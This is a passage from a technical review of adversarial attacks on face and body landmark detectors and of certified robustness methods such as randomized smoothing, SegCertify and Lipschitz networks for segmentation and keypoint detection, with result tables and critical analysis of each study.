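These drops are moderate for fairly strong noise. The reported image quality implies that pixel values typically changed by about 8/255, against a limit of about 10/255. In the two top-down systems, the object detector also lost the person more often, rising from 5 to 16 times per video with ResNet-50. Giving this model the boxes found on the clean frames reduced the damage to its poses, so part of the effect comes from attacking the object detector.

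The results show that hiding a pose model's weights doesn't fully protect it, but they don't establish the four models' worst-case robustness, because an attacker with gradients could search far more efficiently.

### Disturbing landmarks to hinder deepfakes

Face swapping software depends on landmarks to align each face before a neural network replaces it, and then to blend the result into the original picture. In *Landmark Breaker*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed an attack on landmark detection that people could use to protect themselves. They would add a perturbation to their photographs before publishing them, so that deepfake software would misplace the landmarks and produce a poor fake.

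Their attack makes the heatmaps ĥᵢ of the altered image as different as possible from the original heatmaps hᵢ by minimising the sum of their cosines:

$$L=\sum_i\frac{h_i\cdot\hat h_i}{\|h_i\|\,\|\hat h_i\|}$$

The cosine ignores the overall height of a heatmap. If the attack merely lowers a bump to 70% of its height, the cosine stays at 1, so the attacker gains nothing from a change that would leave the landmark in place. If the attack moves a smooth bump of width σ by a distance d, the cosine becomes

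$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)$$

The cosine is 0.37 for a shift of 2σ and 0.02 for a shift of 4σ, so moving the landmark beyond 4σ barely changes the loss. When a false bump as high as the true one appears, the cosine is still 0.71, and the attack can lower it further by erasing the true bump.

Sun and colleagues attacked three face landmark detectors on 600 frames from celebrity videos, using 20 steps with momentum and a budget of 15/255. The table gives the NME as a fraction of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes.

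| Detector | Error without a perturbation | Error with one computed for this detector | Error with one computed for another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.04 (for HRNet), 0.06 (for AVS-SAN) |
| HRNet | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.05 (for FAN), 0.04 (for AVS-SAN) |
| AVS-SAN | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.09 (for either) |

The videos had no annotated landmarks, so Sun and colleagues used HRNet's own predictions as the reference, which makes HRNet's error zero by definition.

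When the attack has access to a detector, it moves that detector's average landmark by almost the full width of the eyes, but it has almost no effect on the other two detectors. Sun and colleagues tried two techniques that improve transfer between classifiers, including random resizing of the image at each step. Neither helped, and both made the attack much weaker on the detector it was designed for. For HRNet, the error fell from 0.87 to 0.14 or less.

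The experiments don't show whether the cosine loss is better than other losses, because the two baseline attacks also used it. The single-step baseline barely moved the landmarks. The iterative baseline without momentum moved them as far as Landmark Breaker did and changed the image less. Momentum helped mainly when the attacked image was then compressed. After JPEG compression at quality 75, FAN's error was 0.77 with momentum and 0.64 without.

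Compression removed most of the attack's effect on HRNet even when the attack used momentum, lowering HRNet's error from 0.87 to 0.24. This is a serious weakness for the intended use, because websites often recompress photographs. The maker of a deepfake can also choose a different landmark detector, and the person publishing the photograph can't know which one. Landmark Breaker is good evidence that face landmark detectors are vulnerable to white-box attacks, but it offers little practical protection against deepfakes.

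### Changing a face instead of adding noise

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked FAN without a limit on individual pixel values. Their attack edits one visible attribute of a face, for instance by adding glasses or making the skin paler. An image generator encodes the face once with its original attributes c and once with the new attributes c′, and the attacker mixes the two sets of features:

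$$f^{*}=\beta\odot E(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot E(x,c')$$

The generator then turns f* back into an image. β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every feature, so the attacker can apply the edit more strongly to some features than others. The attacker searches for the β that brings the landmarks closest to a target, using the Houdini loss and a penalty that keeps β smooth.

One task was to rotate the predicted eye positions by 90 degrees around the face. The other was to push all landmarks out of a central box.

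| Edited attribute | Distance to the rotated eyes | Landmarks still in the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 46.0% |
| Arched eyebrows | 23.4% | 33.9% |
| Smile | 19.2% | 25.4% |
| Fringe | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Pale skin | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| Glasses | 8.6% | 7.5% |

The distance is relative to the size of the face. The paper defines the second measure as the share of landmarks outside the box, but it also marks lower values as better for the attacker, so the figures are presumably the share still inside.

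Glasses and pale skin worked best, while arched eyebrows had little effect. Glasses cover the eyes and pale skin affects the whole face, which gives the attacker more useful pixels to change. Qiu and colleagues report no landmark results for the same edits without optimisation, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the attribute itself. In their main task, identity verification, edits without optimisation almost never succeeded.

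SemanticAdv falls between the two meanings of robustness because its changes look like natural variation, but an attacker optimises them against a particular detector. Training against small pixel changes may not help against this attack. In the face verification experiments, an adversarially trained model was 46.7% accurate under PGD but 10% under SemanticAdv.

### Training on visible changes

Zhu, Li and colleagues used adversarial changes to make a detector more accurate on difficult photographs (*Improving Robustness of Facial Landmark Detection by Defending against Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). Their method, sample-adaptive adversarial training (SAAT), uses a generator network to add visible changes to each training face and trains the detector on both the original and the altered version.

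The generator has three aims. The first is to cause errors, which it pursues by minimising

$$L_F=\frac{1}{\text{heatmap error on the altered face}+0.1}$$

The second is to make another network, the discriminator, classify the altered face as real. The third is to keep the altered face close to the original, with ten times as much weight near the landmarks as elsewhere. Without the last two, the generator could produce a twisted mouth or a third eye, and the original landmark positions would no longer be correct.

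The detector also gives each altered face its own weight, based on the structural similarity (SSIM) between its landmark regions and those of the original:

$$\beta=\max\left(0,\;\ln(\mathrm{SSIM}+0.5)\right)$$

An altered face with a similarity of 0.5 or less has no influence on training. Even one identical to the original has a weight of only 0.41, compared with 1 for the original.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 300W and on Masked 300W, a version with artificial face masks. They used Masked 300W only for testing. The table gives the NME on the full test sets. MDM refines its coordinates in several rounds, and the other two detectors are hourglass networks.

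| Detector | 300W, ordinary training | 300W, SAAT | Masked, ordinary training | Masked, SAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM | 4.78% | 3.98% | 8.44% | 7.68% |
| One hourglass | 4.21% | 3.38% | 10.56% | 7.58% |
| Two hourglasses | 3.76% | 3.29% | 10.94% | 6.58% |

The gains are largest on difficult faces. SAAT lowered the single hourglass's error from 7.13% to 5.10% on the challenging part of 300W, and from 3.50% to 2.96% on the common part. The trained detector is no slower, because the generator is used only in training. The masks are a limited test because, as Khabarlak and Koriashkina point out, every image has the same blue medical mask.

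The ablation results also raise some doubt about the exact size of the gain. When β is zero, the altered faces don't influence the detector, so settings that affect only the generator shouldn't change the error. Yet changing the constant in L_F from 0.1 to 0 with β at zero raised the error from 4.45% to 4.95%. Either the ablation differed from the published formula, or the error can vary by half a point between training runs. Variation that large would be a large share of the 0.83-point gain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it because all three detectors improved.

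None of the main experiments attacks the trained detector with an optimised perturbation inside a fixed budget, so its resistance to a white-box attack is untested. The results show only better accuracy on difficult images, which is robustness in the first sense, although the paper's title refers to defending against adversarial attacks.

There are two reasons to expect the published model to have little resistance to PGD. The generator makes one altered version of a face, whereas the inner loop of adversarial training searches for the worst one. It also avoids large changes close to the landmarks, where a PGD attacker can use the whole budget. Running PGD against the model with a loss on the heatmaps and another on the positions would test this.

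### Is there a common test?

These studies don't share one. They differ in what the attacker may change, how the attack searches and how they measure the damage:

| Study | Allowed change | Search | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 0.25/255 to 32/255 | 1 to 100 gradient steps | PCKh |
| Sun and colleagues | 15/255 | 20 gradient steps | NME, by eye distance |
| The 2026 black-box attack | About 10/255 | Up to 902 queries per frame | OKS |
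| Qiu and colleagues | One edited attribute, no pixel limit | Up to 2,000 gradient steps | NME, by face size |
| Zhu and colleagues | Visible changes, in training only | No attack on the finished detector | NME, by eye distance |

Landmark Breaker and SemanticAdv both attack the same detector, FAN, but even their results can't be compared, because they change images in different ways, have different attack goals and divide errors by different lengths.

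Segmentation has no complete standard either, but 8/255 is a common perturbation budget, SEA combines several strong attacks, and SemSegBench evaluates many models in the same framework. None of the five landmark and pose studies uses a comparable ensemble of attacks, and none of their models appear on a shared robustness leaderboard. Most of these models were trained in the ordinary way, so the studies provide almost no evidence about which training methods improve robustness. Ma and Liang's adversarially trained X-ray landmark detector is a better starting point for that question than any of the face or body detectors.

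A common test for landmark detectors could reuse much of the segmentation checklist, with a few changes. It should attack every intermediate heatmap, not just the last, because doing so changed the hourglass results so much for Shah and colleagues. It should also include the step that finds the face or person, since even a perfect landmark network is useless if it receives the wrong part of the image. The test should report the share of predictions within a fixed tolerance for each landmark at several attack budgets, because an average over all landmarks could hide that a detector still finds the neck but misses both hips.

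## What can be proved about robustness instead of tested?

Even the strongest attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that a prediction can't change within a stated budget, so the share of pixels that are both correct and certified is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

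A certificate may be much too pessimistic, but no later attack can overturn it as long as its assumptions hold.

The most direct kind of proof computes, layer by layer, the range that each output can reach across all permitted images. As networks grow, the computation slows and the ranges become too wide to be useful. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the leading verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

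### Randomized smoothing for a single label

Randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, works for networks of any size because it replaces the classifier f with a new one, g. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f predicts most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

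Suppose f returns class A for at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and any other class for at most p_B. Then g still returns A after any perturbation with an ℓ₂ length of up to

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof rests on overlap. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds are nearly the same. In the worst case, class A still keeps a share of

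$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

When p_B is 1 − p_A, this share stays above one half if δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for a class predicted on 75% of the noisy copies and 0.58 for one predicted on 99%.

The guarantee has two drawbacks. First, the network has to recognise very noisy images, since a σ of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 is 64 grey levels. Second, the evaluator can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies, accepting a small error rate α. Even if all 100 of 100 copies agree, p_A is only known to be above 93.3% at α = 0.001, which limits the radius to 0.38.

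### From one label to a whole map

A segmentation model needs such a test for every pixel. If each test has an error rate of 0.001, an image of 100,000 pixels could have up to 100 false certificates on average. The union bound adds up the error rates of all the tests, so using it to keep the chance of even one false certificate below 0.001 requires an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per pixel.

A lower error rate requires more agreement among the noisy copies. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a class has a probability above 75%. If its probability is 75% or less, the chance that all n copies vote for it is at most 0.75ⁿ, so 25 unanimous copies are enough for an error rate of 0.001 and 65 for 10⁻⁸. Pixels with a few dissenting votes are harder to certify. With 100 copies, a pixel tested alone needs 89 votes, but under the union bound each of the 2.1 million pixels in a full Cityscapes image needs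 98.

A single unstable pixel is also enough to prevent a certificate for the whole map. At the edge of an object, a pixel's label may flip in half of the noisy copies.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, dealt with both problems in a method called SegCertify:

1. Guess each pixel's class from 10 noisy copies.
2. Count the votes for that class in 100 new copies. Reusing the first 10 would favour whichever class happened to win them.
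3. Test whether the class has a probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.75.
4. Correct for the number of tests with Holm's method. It sorts the N pixels by the strength of their evidence, tests the first at α/N, the next at α/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure.
5. Abstain on every pixel that hasn't passed.

All the remaining pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). With α = 0.001, there is at least a 99.9% chance that every certificate in an image is correct. Holm's method gives the same assurance as the union bound but abstains on fewer pixels. In the Cityscapes example, it also lets pixels with 97 votes pass once about 77% of the pixels have passed with 98 or more.

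The table shows results on 100 images from Cityscapes and from Pascal Context, a dataset of everyday scenes with 59 foreground classes. The base network was an HRNet trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. Some versions shrank each noisy image before segmenting it and enlarged the resulting map.

| Dataset | Image scale | σ | Certified ℓ₂ radius | Accuracy of an ordinary model, no attack | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
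|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 97% | 88% | 11% |
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 97% | 34% | 40% |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 96% | 86% | 10% |
| Cityscapes | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 93% | 77% | 20% |
| Pascal Context | Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 77% | 55% | 22% |
| Pascal Context | Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 74% | 36% | 21% |
| Pascal Context | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 59% | 10% | 61% |

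Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which explains why the half-size version performs so much better at σ = 0.5 than the full-size one. The last row and the quarter-scale row for Cityscapes also used τ = 0.95 and 500 copies.

Most abstentions barely reduce accuracy, because they fall on pixels that the model would have misclassified or that the evaluation ignores. But the model tends to abstain at the boundaries between classes, and a distant pedestrian may consist almost entirely of boundary pixels. Pixel accuracy could hide failures on such small objects, as it does in tests with attacks.

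On full-size Cityscapes images, the certified model also had an mIoU of 0.59, slightly above the 0.57 of the same network without smoothing. The 0.59 is probably not a strict lower bound. The increase suggests that abstentions don't count as false positives, but an attack can turn an abstention into a wrong label, which does.

### One perturbation for all pixels

Certifying each pixel separately can understate the robustness of the whole segmentation map. A pixel has no certificate if some perturbation might change its label. Counting all uncertified pixels as successfully attacked assumes the attacker can use a different perturbation for each, but the attacker has to use one perturbation for the whole image.

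Suppose two pixels depend on different halves of the image. Flipping the first pixel's prediction takes a change of length 0.3 in the left half, flipping the second's takes 0.3 in the right half, and the attacker is limited to a total length of 0.4. Neither pixel can be certified separately, because the attacker can flip either one. But flipping both would take a change of length √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so at least one prediction always stays correct. Separate certificates therefore guarantee 0% accuracy, while a collective certificate guarantees 50%.

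*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), by Schuchardt and colleagues, builds on this idea. It divides the image into a grid and gives each part of the output its own noise, weak in the nearby cells and strong in distant ones. If σ_{ad} is the noise in cell d that the method uses for pixel a, the pixel's label is safe as long as

$$\sum_{d}\frac{\|\delta_d\|_2^2}{\sigma_{ad}^2}<\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)\right)^2$$

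where δ_d is the part of the perturbation in cell d and p_a is the probability of the pixel's class. Changes in distant cells hardly count, so an attacker who spends the budget on one corner can't also flip pixels in the opposite corner. A linear program then considers every way to divide the budget among the cells and calculates how many pixels must survive.

In one of the segmentation experiments, the separate certificates reached a radius of at most 0.45, and the linear program extended this to 1.15. The method only helps if the network is sufficiently local, but Fischer, Baader and Vechev point out that modern segmentation networks commonly use information from the whole image. The method is also very slow. Massena and colleagues cite a run on Cityscapes with 153,600 noisy copies that took 1,204 seconds per image.

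### Certificates in a tenth of a second

Massena and colleagues obtain a collective certificate without noise. They build a version of DeepLabV3 that is L-Lipschitz, which means its output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, measured in ℓ₂ length. Standard attention layers don't have this property, so the method can't be used with ordinary transformers.

Suppose a pixel's top two logits differ by m. The shortest change that makes them equal lowers one by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which has a length of m/√2. The input must therefore change by at least

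$$R_a=\frac{m_a}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

before pixel a can flip. The limit L applies to the whole map, so all flipped pixels share one budget, and an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

$$\sum_{a\ \text{flipped}}R_a^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

To find the worst case, the method sorts the pixels by R_a and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the total reaches the budget of ε². This collective bound can be far stronger than separate certificates. If every pixel of a million-pixel map had a radius of only 0.01, separate certificates would guarantee none of the pixels at ε = 0.17, but the collective bound would allow at most 289 flips.

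Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors:

| Method | Network passes per image | Certified accuracy at 0.1 | Certified accuracy at 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.80% | 77.34% | About 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 60 | 53.48% | 38.91% | About 60 s |
| SegCertify | 80 | 83.13% | | 62 s |
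| SegCertify | 120 | | 84.84% | 63 s |

SegCertify does so badly with 60 copies because it corrects for multiple tests. At a radius of 0.17 and σ = 0.2, a label needs a probability above 80%. Even if all 60 copies agree, the error rate is 0.8⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the strictest test for a million pixels requires at most 10⁻⁹. Every pixel fails, so the evaluator has to use a larger σ, which damages the image more. With 120 copies, pixels on which all copies agree pass easily.

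The paper's claim that its method is about 600 times faster depends partly on how SegCertify is implemented. Doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only 3 seconds, so SegCertify evidently spends most of the minute on statistical tests. The result of each test depends only on the number of matching votes, which has 121 possible values for 120 passes. Looking up the results in a table instead of recalculating them for every pixel would probably reduce the gap to a factor of around 100, but SegCertify would still be too slow for a car.

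They also compared certificates with attacks on the same Lipschitz network, using the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. For each of 500 images, they kept the worst result of three minimum-norm attacks. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy was small at small budgets and grew with the budget. Part of the gap comes from the certificate, which allows for output changes that no real image could cause. The rest may come from the attacks being too weak, and testing stronger attacks would show how much.

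A certificate can also be valid but weak. On bowel images, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that the Lipschitz network would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels.

### Better denoising and coarser labels

Training on noise makes a network less accurate. On full-size Cityscapes images, the HRNet's accuracy fell from 97% to 91% even without smoothing. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) addresses this loss by using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean the noisy copies before segmentation. Smoothing treats the denoiser and the segmentation network as a single function, and the proof requires no assumptions about that function, so the certificate holds even if the attacker knows about the denoiser. Many denoising defences, by contrast, rely on untested claims. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their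 Lipschitz networks struggle to match smoothed models that use many noisy copies or diffusion.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by certifying a coarser label where the fine one is unstable. If 60% of the noisy copies label a pixel "car", 35% "truck" and 5% "road", SegCertify abstains at τ = 0.75, but "vehicle" has 95% of the votes and could be certified. That label may be enough for a braking system. These results need a separate column in comparisons, because a certified "vehicle" contains less information than a certified "car".

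*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares another probabilistic approach with randomized smoothing on Cityscapes. It defines its guarantee slightly differently, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with SegCertify's.

### Proofs against patches

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a certificate for a small ℓ₂ radius does not protect against it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed that simple white-box attacks broke most existing patch defences for classifiers, and proposed what they call the first certified one. Yatsura and colleagues (2022) extended certified patch defences to segmentation in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*.

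One way to prove robustness is to make several versions of the image, each with a different part hidden, and give each pixel the label that the model predicts most often across them. Suppose there are ten versions and a patch of the permitted size is visible in at most three of them, wherever the attacker puts it. If the model labels a pixel "road" in nine versions and "car" in one, the patch can change at most three of those labels, so "road" still wins by at least six to four. In general, a label is safe if its lead is more than twice the maximum number of versions in which the patch can be visible.

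For segmentation, the model also has to label the pixels hidden in each masked version of the image. It can fill them in first, but only from the visible parts of that version. Otherwise, the patch could influence votes that the proof treats as safe. The guarantee applies to the stated patch size and does not cover faint noise over the whole image.

### Proving that no landmark moves too far

For a landmark detector, the property to prove is that no point moves more than a distance d from its reference position p_j:

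$$\max_{x'\in X}\;\max_j\;\left\|\hat p_j(x')-p_j\right\|\le d$$

where X is the set of permitted images. If the detector uses the peak rule, this is similar to a classification problem with one class per position. The highest heatmap value within the distance d must exceed every value outside it.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues applied this approach to networks that Boeing had developed to estimate an aircraft's position and orientation during landing. They extended an existing verifier, Venus, to handle these networks, and concluded that verification can help establish the conditions under which such networks operate safely. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues say that the earlier study covered only very slight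 perturbations. They also describe their own 12-million-parameter network as about ten times larger than those in existing work, which suggests that the landing networks had roughly a million parameters.

Luo and colleagues worked with aerial photographs of a parked aeroplane, marked with 23 keypoints. Their permitted images are all the blends of an original X₀ with up to four altered versions:

$$X=\left\{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\omega_iX_i\;:\;\omega_i\ge0,\;\sum_{i=0}^{n}\omega_i=1\right\}$$

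If the altered versions show a person or a vehicle near the aeroplane, the set includes images where the person or vehicle is half-transparent, but not images where the same person stands somewhere else.

They start from the error allowed in the final pose estimate, up to 10 degrees in each rotation and 4 to 20 metres in each direction. From this they derive a separate limit for each keypoint and check all the limits with a standard verifier. A network with 657,000 parameters passed for 55% of the images with four objects beside the aeroplane and for 28% with four objects overlapping it. It also passed for 56% when brightness could vary by 2 grey levels. When the allowed pose error was 1.5 times as large, the ResNet-18, with 12 million parameters, passed for 94% of images with small blocks of random pixels on the aeroplane. Verification took 26 minutes per image on average.

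These proofs assume that every heatmap is symmetric with a single peak. To make verification easier, Luo and colleagues average the heatmap over small cells and check which cell has the highest average. This agrees with the peak rule if the assumption holds. But suppose an attack leaves nine values of 0.5 in the correct cell and creates one value of 0.9 among eight zeros in another. The correct cell still has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1, while the peak rule picks the false point. Targeted attacks on pose networks often produce this kind of second peak. The researchers checked the assumption on thousands of ordinary and altered images, but that doesn't prove it for every blend.

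*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies the keypoints jointly and models the peak rule directly, so it doesn't need the assumption. Separate limits are also stricter than necessary. If a pose estimate tolerates a total error of 4 pixels over two keypoints, separate limits might allow 2 pixels each and reject errors of 3 and 1, which also total 4.

Their method computes a set of heatmaps that is certain to include every heatmap the network can output for the permitted images. It then uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to search this set for keypoints that together violate the tolerance. The network is robust if there is no solution, but finding one is inconclusive because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce. The program initially has about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, one for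 each position in each heatmap. Removing positions that can't affect the outcome leaves about 50 when the objects are beside the aeroplane and roughly 800 to 2,000 when they overlap it.

The table shows the share of images certified with four added objects. The random tests checked 100 blends per image and give an upper bound.

| Pose tolerance | Beside: separate limits | Beside: joint | Beside: random tests | Overlapping: separate limits | Overlapping: joint | Overlapping: random tests |
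|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Half | 0% | 98.0% | 100% | 0% | 46.8% | 100% |
| One fifth | 0% | 62.1% | 99.5% | 0% | 20.9% | 89.0% |
| One tenth | 0% | 7.2% | 90.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 67.9% |

Joint verification is clearly better, but at one tenth of the tolerance the true share could be anywhere between 7.2% and 90.7%. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the oversized set of heatmaps. Random tests are also a weak way to find failures. A blend has only four free weights, so an attack that optimises them would take little compute and could lower the upper bound.

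None of these studies certifies a face or X-ray landmark detector. Median smoothing, a variant of randomized smoothing first used for object detectors, might work for them. It takes the median of each predicted coordinate over many noisy copies of the image. With noise of σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.17 can't move that median outside the middle half of the original noisy predictions, so if that half spans 4 pixels, the coordinate must stay within those 4 pixels.

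### Why certificates don't compare with ℓ∞ results

SegCertify's 88% on Cityscapes may look better than the accuracy of robust models under attack, but the budgets are very different. A full Cityscapes image has d = 1024 × 2048 × 3, or about 6.3 million, colour values. If each changes by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ₂ length of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt d=\frac{8}{255}\times2508\approx79$$

for ε = 8/255. That is more than 450 times the certified radius of 0.17. Conversely, the certificate covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to 0.17/2508, or 0.017/255. In an image saved with whole pixel values, an attacker within this radius could change at most 1,879 of the 6.3 million values, by one grey level each.

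The ℓ₂ certificate covers some changes that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids, such as changing a single colour value by 43 levels. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so a percentage for one can't replace a percentage for the other.

The keypoint proofs cover a different kind of image set. Changing the brightness by up to 2 grey levels shifts all values together, so the permitted images lie along a line. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 would let each of the 12,288 values in the network's 64 by 64 pixel input change independently. A proof for these brightness changes therefore does not establish robustness to adversarial noise of the same size.

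The subtitle of *Position* (2025) states that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security". One practical reason is that a smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model. If a car runs the base network once per frame to save time, it loses the guarantee. A fair comparison would attack the smoothed model with an ℓ₂ budget equal to the certified radius.
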